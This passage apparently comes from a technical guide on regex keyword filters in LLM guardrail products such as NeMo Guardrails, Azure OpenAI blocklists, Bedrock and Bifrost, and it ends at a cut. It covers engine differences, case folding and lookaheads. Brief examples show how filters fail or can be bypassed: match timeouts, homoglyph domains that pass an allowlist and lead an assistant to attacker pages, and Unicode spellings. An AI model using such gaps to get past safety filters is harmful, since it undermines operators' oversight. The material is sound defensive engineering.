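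It is less clear how often attackers exploit them. None of the 490 is in the US government cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. But the researchers also used data from three industry partners to compile a broader list of exploited vulnerabilities, which includes 277 (97 per cent) of the 286 ReDoS flaws published between 2019 and 2023. They suggest that ReDoS may be the type of flaw attackers are most likely to exploit. The 97 per cent rate is surprisingly high given that the government catalogue lists none, so it needs confirmation from other data.

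Developers can use tools to scan their regexes for dangerous patterns, but their results often differ. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five of these tools on more than 3,000 regexes. At least one tool flagged 1,411 regexes, but 1,051 of those (74 per cent) were flagged by only one tool, and all five flagged only five. A clean result from one tool is therefore only weak evidence that a regex is safe. A rule combining the tools' results classified 440 of 2,853 regexes from one popular public library as vulnerable, so copying a regex from such a library isn't safe either.

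Automatic repair can break a filter in a different way. The repair tool in the study often adds `^` and `$`, so that the regex has to match the entire text. That may suit a form that checks for a valid date. On a blocklist, `^silk[\s_-]+lanterns?$` would match "silk lantern" on its own but miss "When does silk lantern launch?".

An automaton engine is a more reliable solution. An operator who has to keep a backtracking engine can limit message length and the time allowed for each match. When a match runs out of time, the operator must either block the message, which inconveniences innocent users, or allow it, which gives attackers a way past the filter.

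### Moving a pattern to another program

Switching to a safer engine can change what a regex matches. These differences between three common engines, with their usual settings, affect ordinary blocklist entries:

| Regex | Text | Python | JavaScript | RE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `silk\slantern` | The name with a no-break space | Match | Match | No match |
| `\bшёлк\b` | The Russian word for "silk" | Match | No match | No match |
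| `\d` | ٣, an Eastern Arabic 3 | Match | No match | No match |

In RE2, `\s` matches only a few basic whitespace characters, so a company that moved its filter from Python to RE2 would stop catching the project name when someone copied it with a no-break space. The Russian entry fails in JavaScript and RE2 because `\b` treats only unaccented Latin letters, digits and underscores as word characters. Neither a space nor "ш" counts as one, so there is no boundary between them, and the entry would miss the word in an ordinary Russian sentence.

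In some languages, `\d` matches digits from other scripts as well as 0 to 9. *What 262,715 Regex Questions on Stack Overflow Haven't Answered* reports that `\d` matches about 770 digits in Rust and about 370 in .NET. A filter may benefit from catching numbers in any script, but a later program that expects only 0 to 9 may misread them or crash. An author who wants only those ten digits can write `[0-9]`.

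Many of the developers surveyed or interviewed for *Regexes are Hard* (2023) were unaware that reusing a regex elsewhere carried a risk, and one described regexes as "consistent across languages". Some differences between engines produce an error when the program compiles the regex, but those in the table don't. Operators can find them by running the same test messages through the old and new engines.

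Copying a regex into a configuration file can change it too. YAML, a common format for such files, interprets backslash escapes inside double quotes, so `"\bsilk lantern\b"` puts a backspace character (code point 8) at each end of the phrase. The file loads without an error, but the regex now matches only text that contains those backspaces, which ordinary messages don't. Doubling the backslashes, as in `"\\bsilk lantern\\b"`, preserves the word boundaries. YAML leaves backslashes alone inside single quotes, so doubling them there would make the regex look for a literal backslash.

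### Regex filters in NeMo Guardrails and Azure OpenAI

The regex check in NeMo Guardrails takes its patterns from a YAML file, and NVIDIA tells users to double the backslashes in them. The file has separate lists for user input, model output and retrieved passages, so an operator who wants to block "silk lantern" in both questions and answers has to put it on two lists. Each list has its own setting for ignoring case, which is off by default. For each list used, the operator also has to add the check to the steps that run at that stage.

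A regex can easily miss the obvious spelling of a phrase. One of NVIDIA's sample patterns contains `do[_-]?not[_-]?share`, which matches "do-not-share", "do_not_share" and "donotshare", but not "do not share", because the character classes don't include a space. Adding `\s` to both classes would fix it.

When the check finds a match, it returns the original text and the pattern that matched, but not the matching words. An operator can usually find those words by reading the message if each pattern covers only one name or a few related ones. According to the manual, patterns should follow Python's regex rules, which suggests that the check runs on Python's standard engine. If so, it has no built-in time limit, and operators should test each pattern on long messages that don't match.

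In Microsoft's blocklists for Azure OpenAI models, a setting called `isRegex` marks each entry as a regex or a literal phrase. If someone enters `\bsilk[\s_-]+lanterns?\b` but leaves the setting at "false", the filter looks for those exact characters, including the backslashes and brackets, and misses the project name "silk lantern". If a literal product name is marked as a regex instead, any dot in it becomes a wildcard. Microsoft's guide doesn't specify the regex engine, so an operator has to test how it treats no-break spaces or Russian words.

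If a prompt matches, the service returns an error with code 400. If the model's reply matches, the service cuts the reply off and returns code 200, which normally means success, with a note that the content filter ended the reply. An application that checks only the code would treat the shortened reply as complete.

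## Case-insensitive matching

Most people would write a project's name with capitals, so a filter that searches only for lowercase "silk lantern" misses many of the messages it is meant to catch. Listing every combination of small and capital letters isn't practical, because the name's eleven letters allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 spellings. Developers instead make the filter ignore case, usually by lowercasing, by case folding or with a regex setting. The three methods give the same results on ordinary English text but differ on some letters.

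### Lowercasing, folding and the ignore-case flag

The simplest method is to convert both the message and the list entry to lowercase before comparing them. If the program converts only the message, an entry stored as "Silk Lantern" can never match. Lowercasing a regex is unsafe because it changes `\S` to `\s`, which matches only the characters that `\S` excludes. For example, `silk\Slantern` matches "silk-lantern", but after lowercasing it matches "silk lantern" instead.

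Case folding replaces each character with a standard form meant for comparison, not display. The Unicode Consortium defines two strings as matching regardless of case if their folded forms are identical. Most folded text is lowercase, but Cherokee letters fold to uppercase.

Folding can be more reliable than lowercasing, for example in Greek. Lowercase sigma is written ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere, so "light" is φως in lowercase and ΦΩΣ in capitals. To lowercase ΦΩΣ correctly, a program has to check the sigma's position. According to Ruby's *Case Mapping*, the programming language doesn't currently support such context-dependent changes, so it produces φωσ, which doesn't match an entry for φως. Folding turns Σ, σ and ς all into σ, so ΦΩΣ and φως match.

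A regex engine's ignore-case flag makes it treat the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter as equal. In Python, Go and Rust, `(?i)` at the start of a pattern turns the flag on, while JavaScript uses an `i` after the pattern. The engine searches the original text, so a filter can use the match positions to redact exactly the matched characters.

Some programs ignore case only for the 26 letters of English. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* calls this ASCII case-insensitive matching, after the basic character set that contains those letters. Such matching treats "SILK" and "silk" as the same, but not "ШЁЛК" and "шёлк", the Russian word for "silk".

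### Simple and full folding

Unicode defines two kinds of case folding, which treat most letters identically. Simple folding always replaces one code point with one code point, while full folding can replace one with several, as when it turns the German letter ß into "ss".

The German name for the Silk Road is "Seidenstraße", normally written "SEIDENSTRASSE" in capitals. Full case folding converts both to "seidenstrasse". Lowercasing and simple case folding don't change ß to ss, so an entry for either spelling misses the other.

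Full folding has drawbacks too. W3C warns that it removes information that a program can't recover, since a double s in German doesn't always stand for ß. "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass) become the same string, so an entry for one also matches the other. Folding can also change the length of the text. "Seidenstraße" has 12 characters, and its folded form has 13. If a filter finds "silk lantern" later in the folded message and deletes the same positions from the original, it leaves the "s" of "silk" and deletes the character after "lantern".

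Many regex engines use simple folding, which replaces each character with a single character. Rust's *Unicode conformance* explains that this one-to-one replacement makes it straightforward to ignore case in character classes. A class such as `[ß]` matches one character, and it is unclear whether it should also match the two characters in "ss". In 2011 the Unicode Consortium considered dropping some of its requirements for regex engines after questions about case-insensitive matching. Davis (2011) explained in *Draft PRI Text on Unicode Regular Expression Guidelines* that those requirements had caused problems in practice.

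Ruby's case-insensitive flag equates "ss" with ß, which can break a pattern that contains a lookbehind, a condition on the text before a position. The engine raised an error for certain letter combinations because their length could vary. In *Regexp with lookbehind and case-insensitivity raises RegexpError*, Goto considered the expansion overkill.

Programs that compare plain strings also differ. Go's function for case-insensitive string comparison uses simple folding. A user who asked for clearer documentation of Go's *strings* package thought this could surprise people, because Python 3 and Swift default to full folding. A literal list can therefore match "SEIDENSTRASSE" in a Python filter but miss it after a developer rewrites the filter in Go.

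Case folding does not make an accented letter with a single code point equal to the same letter followed by a separate accent, so a filter also has to normalise the text.

### Long s, the Turkish i and the Kelvin sign

The s, i and k in "silk" each have unusual related characters. The long s, ſ, is an old form of the lowercase s that English printers used until about 1800. Turkish has both a dotless ı, whose capital is I, and a dotted i, whose capital is İ, as separate letters. The Kelvin sign, for the unit of temperature, looks like a capital K but has its own code point.

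Nobody has to be evading a filter for these characters to appear. A transcription of an eighteenth-century book may contain "ſilk", and someone typing the project name in capitals on a Turkish keyboard may produce "SİLK LANTERN". In Python, the entry "silk" gives these results:

| Text | Lowercasing | Full folding | Ignore-case flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILK | Match | Match | Match |
| ſilk | No match | Match | Match |
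| sılk | No match | No match | Match |
| SİLK | No match | No match | Match |
| "sil" + Kelvin sign | Match | Match | Match |

Lowercasing doesn't change the long s (ſ) or the dotless ı because both are already lowercase. Unicode's standard case folding doesn't convert ı to i either. Python converts the dotted İ to two code points, an ordinary "i" and a combining dot, whether it lowercases or folds the letter. In "sİlk", the dot then separates the "i" from the "l", so the filter doesn't find "silk".

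Python still matches the dotted İ when the `re.IGNORECASE` flag is on. Barnett (2017), in *re.IGNORECASE strips combining character from lower case*, explained that the regex module works with individual code points. A 2024 bug report by HarryLHW showed that the match still occurred in Python 3.13, and that Python didn't treat ß and "ss" as equal with the flag on. The current manual for Python's *re* module describes the İ match as normal behaviour. With the flag on, `[a-z]` matches the 52 small and capital English letters and four other characters, including İ.

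Other engines accept fewer of them. Nyffenegger (2020), in */i considered harmful*, tested the long s, the dotless ı and the Kelvin sign in Python 3.8, Ruby 2.7, Go 1.13 and version 13 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Current documentation confirms the results for Python but shows that JavaScript has a second mode, which gives different answers. The table shows whether each engine's ignore-case flag equates the character with its English letter:

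| Engine | ſ and s | ı and i | İ and i | Kelvin sign and k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JavaScript, `i` alone | No | No | No | No |
| JavaScript, `i` with `u` or `v` | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ruby | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Go | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rust | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for Rust and for JavaScript's second mode follow from simple folding. Scherer (2023), in *Add Simple_Case_Folding mappings for three existing characters*, lists s, S and ſ as equal under simple folding, and k, K and the Kelvin sign as equal to each other. Simple folding has no replacement for either Turkish letter unless a program adopts Turkish rules. Go's engine also uses simple folding, and RE2 should behave the same way. The evidence for Ruby is still the 2020 test, which didn't include İ. Since full folding turns İ into two code points, a single "i" probably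 doesn't match it.

The two JavaScript rows differ because the `u` and `v` flags put the engine in a Unicode-aware mode. MDN's *RegExp.prototype.ignoreCase* explains that, outside this mode, the engine doesn't convert a character outside the basic Latin letters into one of them. A developer who adds `u` for another reason therefore also changes which spellings the filter catches.

With the case-insensitive flag on, `silk` matches 16 spellings in JavaScript's ordinary mode, 36 in Go and Rust, and 72 in Python, which accepts three forms of s, four of i, two of l and three of k.

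These equivalences can cause errors in character classes. Under a rule in a Unicode Consortium review document, ignoring case adds the simple case equivalents of every character in a class. In Ruby 1.9, a user tried to delete everything that matched `[\W]`, which should cover only characters that aren't letters, digits or underscores. With the ignore-case flag on, the command also deleted upper- and lowercase k and s from the alphabet. Ruby had probably counted the long s and the Kelvin sign as non-word characters and then added their ordinary equivalents. A filter that removed punctuation this way would have turned "silk" into "il" before checking the blocklist.

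### Blocklists and allowlists

On a blocklist, these extra matches usually help. A reader would take "sılk lantern" for the project name, and Python's flag catches it without a separate entry. Harmless messages rarely contain such spellings, so the extra matches improve recall somewhat and barely reduce precision.

The extra matches are less useful if the target can contain only English letters. GitLab's *Fix case folding mistakes*, a change to rules for detecting leaked passwords and keys, stopped `(?i)` from matching unintended characters in place of k and s.

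The same matches are dangerous on an allowlist, which contains the only strings a program will accept. Nyffenegger describes a website that accepts a link only if the link's host name ends in a trusted domain, ignoring case. An attacker registers that domain with a dotless ı in place of the i. Python 3.8.1 accepted the attacker's domain, while the Ruby, Go and Node versions in the test rejected it.

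The company could make the same mistake with its chat assistant. If the assistant is allowed to open web pages only at "silklantern.example", and the check uses Python's ignore-case flag, the check would also accept "sılklantern.example", which could belong to someone else. The assistant would then read whatever that person had put on the page.

Nyffenegger advises developers to avoid the flag if they can. Python also has an ASCII flag, which limits case-insensitive matching to the English letters and would make the check reject the second domain. But it also restricts `\s`, `\d`, `\w` and `\b` to ASCII, so blocklist patterns in Python would miss the same no-break spaces and Russian words that they miss in RE2. The ASCII flag therefore suits an allowlist of web addresses better than a blocklist for several languages.

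### When capitals carry meaning

Case-insensitive matching can't distinguish some keywords from ordinary words. An entry for "US" also matches "us", one of the most common words in English, so the filter would flag a large share of harmless messages. "WHO", "IT", and names such as "Will" and "Mark" cause the same problem.

Keeping case doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a health charity wants its chatbot to pass questions about AIDS to a nurse, and uses a whole-word entry to find them:

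| Message | About the disease? | Case-sensitive entry | Entry that ignores case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can I get tested for AIDS? | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| is aids curable | Yes | Missed | Flagged |
| My hearing aids keep whistling. | No | Not flagged | Flagged |
| HEARING AIDS HALF PRICE | No | Flagged | Flagged |

Both entries have a precision of 50 per cent on these four messages. Ignoring case raises recall from 50 to 100 per cent, but the charity might receive far more questions about hearing aids than about the disease. It would then have to decide whether the nurse's time matters more than the missed questions.

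A case-sensitive entry works best in edited text, where writers use capitals consistently. It suits company memos or training documents better than chat messages, where people often leave capitals out. Even in edited text, an entry for "Silk", short for the project name, would wrongly match "Silk shrinks in hot water", because the word begins the sentence.

Case-sensitive matching also works well for codes with a fixed format. If a company's project numbers look like "SL2041", the regex `\b[A-Z]{2}\d{4}\b` matches two capitals followed by four digits. With the ignore-case flag on, it also matches "in2026", a typo for "in 2026".

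An operator can set case sensitivity separately for each phrase in a regex list. In Python, `(?i:silk lantern)` ignores case for that phrase alone, and `(?-i:AIDS)` requires capitals even if the rest of the pattern ignores case. However, `(?-i:AIDS)` can't match anything if the filter has already converted the message to lowercase.

### Defaults in filtering products

Case-insensitive matching is off by default in NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA turns it on in most of its sample configurations, but one sample leaves it off in a filter that blocks the word "classified" in retrieved documents. A memo marked "CLASSIFIED" in capitals, as such markings often are, would pass that filter and reach the model.

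AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between applications and language models, ignores case by default when matching literal entries, according to API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails*. It also accepts regexes in Rust's syntax, which are normally case-sensitive. An operator who replaces the literal entry "silk lantern" with `silk[\s_-]+lantern` to catch hyphens and underscores may therefore stop catching "Silk Lantern". Starting the regex with `(?i)` prevents this.

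The same gap can appear when a company moves its list to another product. In AISIX, the literal entry "silk lantern" catches "Is Silk Lantern over budget?". If someone copies the entry into NeMo Guardrails without changing the case setting, the filter lets that question through. The entry is a valid regex, so it loads without an error. The filter still blocks the name in lowercase, so a quick test with "silk lantern" would not reveal the problem.

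The operator can avoid this by testing each entry in lowercase, with initial capitals and in all capitals, before and after the move. A company with staff or customers in Turkey should add "SİLK LANTERN" to the test. AISIX has a monitoring mode that logs matches without blocking them, so an operator can also compare the number of matches in real traffic.

Moving a list from NeMo Guardrails to AISIX causes a more obvious failure. If a case-sensitive entry for "US" became a literal entry in AISIX, it would block every message that contains "us", and users would soon complain. By contrast, employees whose questions about Silk Lantern get through have no reason to report it.

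## Lookaheads and conditions on the surrounding text

A lookahead is a part of a regex that sets a condition on the text after a position. The engine tests the condition and then returns to that position, so the test adds no text to the match. A positive lookahead, `(?=...)`, requires the text to match the pattern inside it, while a negative lookahead, `(?!...)`, requires it not to match. A lookbehind, `(?<=...)` or `(?<!...)`, applies the same kind of condition to the text before a position. Programmers call all four forms lookarounds.

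The regex `silk(?= lantern)` matches only the first word of "silk lantern". The engine matches "silk", checks that " lantern" comes next, and returns to the position after the "k". A filter that redacts matches would therefore remove "silk" and leave " lantern". The regex `silk(?! lantern)` matches nothing in that phrase but matches "silk" in "silk scarves".

Barrière and Pit-Claudel found lookarounds in 5.19 per cent of about 1.5 million regexes from software packages and websites. String filters use them mainly to require two terms in any order or to allow a term in a harmless context.

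### Requiring two terms in any order

An employee might write "the lantern project, silk for short", which no pattern for the phrase "silk lantern" will match. The regex `^(?=.*silk)(?=.*lantern)` flags any one-line message that contains both words. On "Is the lantern made of silk?" a backtracking engine works as follows:

1. It matches `^` at the start of the message.
2. For the first lookahead, `.*` takes the whole message, and the engine steps back until it finds "silk".
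3. It returns to the start and finds "lantern" in the same way.
4. Both conditions hold, so it reports a match at the start of the message, with a length of zero.

When a regex consists only of lookaheads, its match contains no text. That is enough for a filter that blocks messages, but a filter that redacts has nothing to replace, and a log of matched text will contain an empty string. Adding `.*` to the end of the regex makes the match cover the line.

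Without lookaheads, the pattern has to list every possible order of the terms, as in `silk.*lantern|lantern.*silk`. Three terms have six orders and five have 120, whereas a pattern with lookaheads needs only one more condition for each added term.

Either version also flags "My silk scarf caught on the lantern". Both would flag a message that mentions silkworms and lanternfish too, unless each word has `\b` on both sides.

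### Line breaks, starting positions and distance

The dot normally matches any character except a line break, and `^` normally matches only at the start of the text, so the regex above checks only the first line of a message. An employee who types "Hi," and asks about the silk lantern on the next line gets past the filter without trying to.

In Python, Go and RE2, `(?s)` at the start of a regex lets the dot match line breaks. JavaScript uses an `s` flag after the regex. These are the results in Python, with a slash marking the line break:

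| Regex | Hi, / is the silk lantern late? | Is silk late? / I mean the lantern project. |
|---|---|---|
| `^(?=.*silk)(?=.*lantern)` | No match | No match |
| `(?=.*silk)(?=.*lantern)` | Match | No match |
| `(?s)^(?=.*silk)(?=.*lantern)` | Match | Match |

(RE2 and Go accept `(?s)` but not the lookaheads.)

Removing `^` catches the message with the greeting because the engine can then start on the second line. But it also slows the search, because a backtracking engine tries again at the next position whenever the conditions fail. On a single line of 10,000 characters without "silk", it reads 10,000 + 9,999 + … + 1 characters, or about 50 million. With `^`, it needs only one attempt from the start.

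Chained lookaheads also don't limit where the terms appear. Suppose an author wants to redact both words and writes `(?=.*silk)(?=.*lantern).{5}`, where `.{5}` matches any five characters. In "Hello, is the silk lantern late?" the regex matches "Hello", because both conditions are true at the start of the message and the engine then takes the next five characters, so the filter would remove the greeting and leave the project name.

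The pattern `silk.{0,30}lantern|lantern.{0,30}silk` requires the words to be close together, with at most 30 characters between them. The match includes both words and the text between them, so a redacting filter can remove the whole passage.

### Excusing a harmless context

If the company blocks "silk" as a short form of the project name, it can use `silk(?!worm)` to exempt "silkworm". The exemption applies to each occurrence separately, so the filter still flags "Do silkworms eat silk lantern budgets?" because of the second "silk". It also flags "silkscreen" and "silk worm" with a space. The pattern `silk(?!worm|screen)` exempts "silkscreen" as well.

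The pattern `silk(?!\s*worm)` excludes "silk worm" as well as "silkworm" because the optional space is inside the lookahead. With the space outside, as in `silk\s*(?!worm)`, the filter still flags "silk worm". At first `\s*` matches the space, and the lookahead fails because "worm" follows. The engine then backtracks so that `\s*` matches nothing, and the lookahead succeeds because the next character is now a space instead of a "w".

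Exempting a whole message is riskier. The regex `^(?!.*porch).*silk lantern` ignores any one-line message that mentions a porch, so it lets through "I bought a silk lantern for the porch" but also "I left the silk lantern budget on the porch".

Here the `^` affects the result as well as the speed. Without it, the filter flags "For the porch, is a silk lantern safe?" because the engine can start matching after the "p" of "porch", where the rest of the message lacks the full word. The exemption then works only if "porch" comes after the project name.

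A negative lookbehind can stop a filter from flagging "a silk lantern" while still catching "the silk lantern budget". In Python, `(?<!\ba )silk lantern` does this, but it also misses "Do we have a silk lantern budget?". It still flags "a  silk lantern" with two spaces, and replacing the space in the lookbehind with `\s+` causes an error because, as *what 262,715 regex questions on stack overflow haven't answered* notes, Python's standard engine doesn't support variable-length lookbehinds.

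Lookaheads cause another problem when a service displays a model's reply as it arrives. If the reply so far ends in "silk", `silk(?!worm)` matches because nothing follows yet, and the filter may block a reply whose next token would have been "worm". To avoid this, the filter has to wait for one to four more characters, or for the end of the reply, before deciding. It may have to wait much longer to apply a rule that requires both "silk" and "lantern" anywhere in the reply, because the second word could come several paragraphs after the first.

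### Lookaheads and automata

A regular language is a set of strings that an automaton with a finite number of states can recognise. Lookaheads make some of these sets easier to describe, but they don't add any new ones. For example, this regex flags the same messages as `silk(?!worm)`:

`silk($|[^w]|w($|[^o])|wo($|[^r])|wor($|[^m]))`

It lists every way the text after "silk" can differ from "worm": the text ends, the next letter isn't "w", the letter after "w" isn't "o", and so on. It is much harder to read, and its match can include extra characters after "silk", which a filter that redacts matches would also remove.

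An automaton for the rule that requires two terms has to record whether the text so far contains neither word, only "silk", only "lantern" or both, which makes four combinations. A rule that requires ten terms has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the automaton also has to track partly read words.

*Translation of Regular Expression with Lookahead into Finite State Automaton* (Morihata, 2026) gives a general method for converting regexes with lookaheads into finite automata. An ordinary construction builds an automaton for each part of a regex and joins them together. This doesn't work directly with lookaheads, because a lookahead can test text that later parts of the regex also have to match.

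Morihata's solution is a Boolean automaton, which combines states with "and", "or" and "not". At a lookahead, it checks both the condition and the rest of the regex. The rest of the regex must match, and the condition must succeed if the lookahead is positive or fail if it is negative. At any point in the text, a logical formula such as "(A and B) or C" records which combinations of states would lead to a match.

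To get an ordinary automaton, Morihata turns each different formula into a state. With m Boolean states there are 2ᵐ combinations of true and false. A formula gives a yes or no for each combination, so there can be 2 to the power of 2ᵐ different formulas:

| Boolean states | Combinations of true and false | Possible formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |

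This doubly exponential growth is an upper limit, and most regexes should need far fewer states. Morihata also describes a version that can record which text each part of the regex matched. In that version only the length of the lookaheads contributes to the double exponent, so short lookaheads should be manageable.

*Regular Expressions with Lookahead* (Berglund, van der Merwe and van Litsenborgh, 2021) shows that the Boolean automaton needs at most three more states than the length of the regex. The growth comes from converting this automaton to an ordinary one. *Succinctness of regular expressions with interleaving, intersection and counting* proves that doubly exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable for regexes with an intersection operator, which requires the same text to match two patterns. Lookaheads are similar but not identical to intersection, so this proof doesn't establish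 whether the same is true for them.

Morihata's paper is dated August 2026, but it is an English translation of an article that Morihata (2012) published in Japanese, and its claims about earlier research date from the original. It uses Ruby 1.8.7 as the current version and states that nobody has explicitly proved that regexes with lookaheads describe regular languages. Even the original acknowledged that this result followed indirectly from earlier work on automata that process trees. The paper's statement that there has been almost no formal discussion of lookaheads no longer holds, because the translation adds a list of later studies, including the one by Berglund and colleagues.

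### Matching in linear time

A program doesn't have to build Morihata's large automaton to match lookaheads efficiently. The method of Barrière and Pit-Claudel reads the text in both directions. For `silk(?!worm)` and the text "silkworm or silk lantern", it works like this:

1. The engine reads the text backwards and records every position where "worm" begins. There is one, after the fourth character.
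2. It then reads forwards and looks for "silk". It completes the word after the fourth character, but the table shows that "worm" begins there, so it discards the match.
3. It completes "silk" again after the sixteenth character. The table has no "worm" at that position, so the engine reports a match.

If a regex has r characters and the text has s, the running time is O(r × s). The table needs one yes-or-no entry for each lookaround at each position. For two lookaheads and a chat message of 10,000 characters, that is about 20,000 entries, which take up little memory. However, the engine can't start reading backwards until it has the whole text, so this method doesn't suit a filter that checks a reply as it arrives.

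Lookbehinds are easier because they depend only on text the engine has already read. If the engine doesn't need to save any of that text, it can check them during a single forward pass without a full table. Barrière and Pit-Claudel added this method to the linear-time engine in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Node. V8 uses its backtracking engine by default, so developers have to turn on the linear one.

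EPFL has also added lookbehinds to a separate copy of RE2 with a change of just under 300 lines. The copy doesn't support lookaheads, which EPFL leaves for future work.

Mamouras and Chattopadhyay independently developed a similar method in *Efficient Matching of Regular Expressions with Lookaround Assertions* (2024). In their tests, it was several times faster than PCRE and Java's regex library, and its running time, unlike that of the two libraries, grew no faster than the length of the text. Chattopadhyay, Li and Mamouras later formalised a linear-time algorithm in *Verified and Efficient Matching of Regular Expressions with Lookaround* (2025), and believe they were the first to do so. The approach in *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) still uses backtracking but stores earlier results so that the engine doesn't repeat work.

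A regex with a lookahead can still be unsafe despite these results. According to *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* (2026), JavaScript regexes with lookarounds take at most polynomial time to match if they have neither backreferences nor repetitions with set limits, such as `{0,30}`. Adding backreferences makes matching PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. People who write blocklists can usually avoid combining lookarounds with backreferences.

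### Benchmarks of common workarounds

Programmers often use lookaheads because their engine has no operator for "not" or "and". The most viewed regex question on Stack Overflow (5.5 million views) is about finding lines that don't contain a given word.

Varatalu, who builds the regex engine RE#, measured the usual answers in *what 262,715 regex questions on stack overflow haven't answered*. RE# has operators for "not" (`~`) and "and" (`&`), so it doesn't need lookaheads for these tasks. He compared it with PCRE2, a widely used backtracking engine, and fancy-regex, which adds backtracking features to Rust's engine. The tests for lines without a word, prefix or suffix used 100 lines of about 100 characters each, except where the table gives a single long line. Times are in microseconds, and W, P and S stand for the word, prefix and suffix:

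| Task | fancy-regex | PCRE2 | RE# |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word, `^((?!W).)*$` | 386.9 | 274.5 | 2.55 |
| No word, `^(?!.*W).*$` | 97.3 | 115.4 | 2.73 |
| No prefix, `^(?!P).*` | 86.8 | 5.2 | 2.52 |
| No suffix, `.*(?<!S)$` | 69.9 | 6.0 | 2.18 |
| No suffix, one line of 10 KB | 1,030,000 | 204.6 | 14.86 |
| Two terms, match | 66.3 | 86.6 | 3.4 |
| Two terms, no match | 138.0 | 181.4 | 0.448 |
| Several words in any order, match | 190.1 | 267.1 | 0.499 |
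| Several words in any order, no match | 330.2 | 372.6 | 14.1 |

The two regexes for a line without the word W match the same lines. `^((?!W).)*$` tests for the word before every character, while `^(?!.*W).*$` tests once per line. Switching to the second made fancy-regex about four times as fast and PCRE2 more than twice as fast, so an author can speed up matching without changing engines.

Matching time can depend heavily on line length. In the suffix test, fancy-regex took about 70 microseconds on 100 short lines but 1.03 seconds on a single line with roughly the same amount of text. Varatalu found a similar problem with the lookbehind `(?<=From:.*)alice` in Java. Matching took 1.73 seconds on 29 KB of text and 6.87 seconds on 58 KB, about four times as long for twice the text.

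RE# was the fastest in every row, but Varatalu chose tasks that suit its operators. He also didn't compare the lookaheads with two plain searches combined in code, which is the simplest alternative for many filters. Most of the differences are too small to notice on a single chat message, but they matter more for training data. In the two-term test, PCRE2 took 181.4 microseconds to check a document, so it would need about half an hour for 10 million similar documents, while RE# would need 4.5 seconds.

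### Filters that refuse lookarounds

Many filtering products don't accept lookarounds. Amazon Bedrock lets customers add regexes to its filter for sensitive information, which is separate from its word filter. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* says these regexes can't use lookarounds but doesn't give a reason. Bedrock also limits each regex to 500 characters.

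Bifrost checks requests to language models and the models' responses. One suggested use of its regex filter is blocking internal project names. The filter rejects patterns that contain lookaheads, lookbehinds or backreferences because it uses Go's regex engine, which accepts the same syntax as RE2. AISIX, which takes regexes in Rust's syntax, probably rejects them too.

Google leaves lookarounds out of RE2 because it excludes any feature for which only backtracking solutions are known. That reason no longer applies to lookarounds, because linear-time methods now exist for them. But an engine's developers would still have to add and maintain the new code, and lookaheads would need extra memory.

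Python accepts the lookahead in `silk(?!worm)`, but RE2 returns an error when it compiles the pattern. The regex check in NeMo Guardrails follows Python's rules, so it should accept lookaheads. Microsoft's customers have to test whether its blocklists accept them.

Bifrost's "Allowed values" setting can replace some negative lookaheads. It skips a match if the entire matched text equals a value on a list, ignoring case. To allow mentions of silkworms, the operator can use the regex `silk\w*`, which matches the whole word, and put "silkworm" and "silkworms" on the list. The regex `silk` wouldn't work because it would match only "silk", which isn't on the list.

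### Replacing lookaheads with code

A developer who can change the filter's code can write each condition as a separate search. In Python, if `text` is the message in lowercase, this replaces the lookaheads for two terms:

`"silk" in text and "lantern" in text`

Checking for each word separately and joining the checks with `and` works across line breaks, accepts the words in either order and doesn't backtrack. A third word needs only another `and`. The filter can also log which words it found, whereas the lookahead version returns an empty match.

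The exemption for silkworms takes two steps. The program finds every word or part of a word that begins with "silk", then checks whether each one is on a list of harmless words:

`allowed = {"silkworm", "silkworms"}`

`any(w not in allowed for w in re.findall(r"silk\w*", text))`

The result is `True` if the filter should flag the message. It differs from the lookahead in one useful way:

| Text | `silk(?!worm)` | Code |
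|---|---|---|
| silk lantern | Flagged | Flagged |
| silkworm | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| silkworm and silk lantern | Flagged | Flagged |
| silkworm_budget.xlsx | Not flagged | Flagged |

The lookahead exempts anything that begins with "silkworm", including the file name, while the code exempts only the two words on the list. A shorter version, `"silk" in text and "silkworm" not in text`, would wrongly exempt the whole message "silkworm and silk lantern".

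For exempting harmless words, the lookahead is shorter than the code and about as easy to read, but a reviewer can add a word to the code's list without understanding regexes. For checking two terms, the code is clearer and avoids the problems with line breaks and starting positions. Both code versions take time roughly proportional to the length of the message.

Many operators can edit only a list of patterns. NeMo Guardrails flags a message that matches any pattern on the list, so separate entries for "silk" and "lantern" would flag every message that contains either word. To require both words in an engine that doesn't support lookaheads, the operator has to list their possible orders in one regex. This takes 27 characters for "silk" and "lantern", and 131 if "budget" is also required. Adding "launch" as a fourth word brings the total to 719 if the operator writes out all 24 orders in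 full, which is more than Bedrock allows.

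## How often string filters err on ordinary text

Most people whose messages pass through a string filter aren't trying to evade it, but the filter still makes mistakes on their messages.

Suppose an AI company's assistant receives a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. The filter catches 60 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
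|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 4,995 | 5,595 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 994,005 | 994,405 |

If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 60 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones will make 600 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones per million messages, a precision of about 11 per cent. If one message in ten were harmful, the same filter would make 60,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, a precision of 93 per cent. For half of its flags to be correct when one message in a thousand is harmful, it could wrongly flag only about 0.06 per cent of harmless messages.

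Accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter sorts correctly, is misleading here because so few messages should be flagged. This filter is 99.5 per cent accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

### Ten keywords on 1.7 million comments

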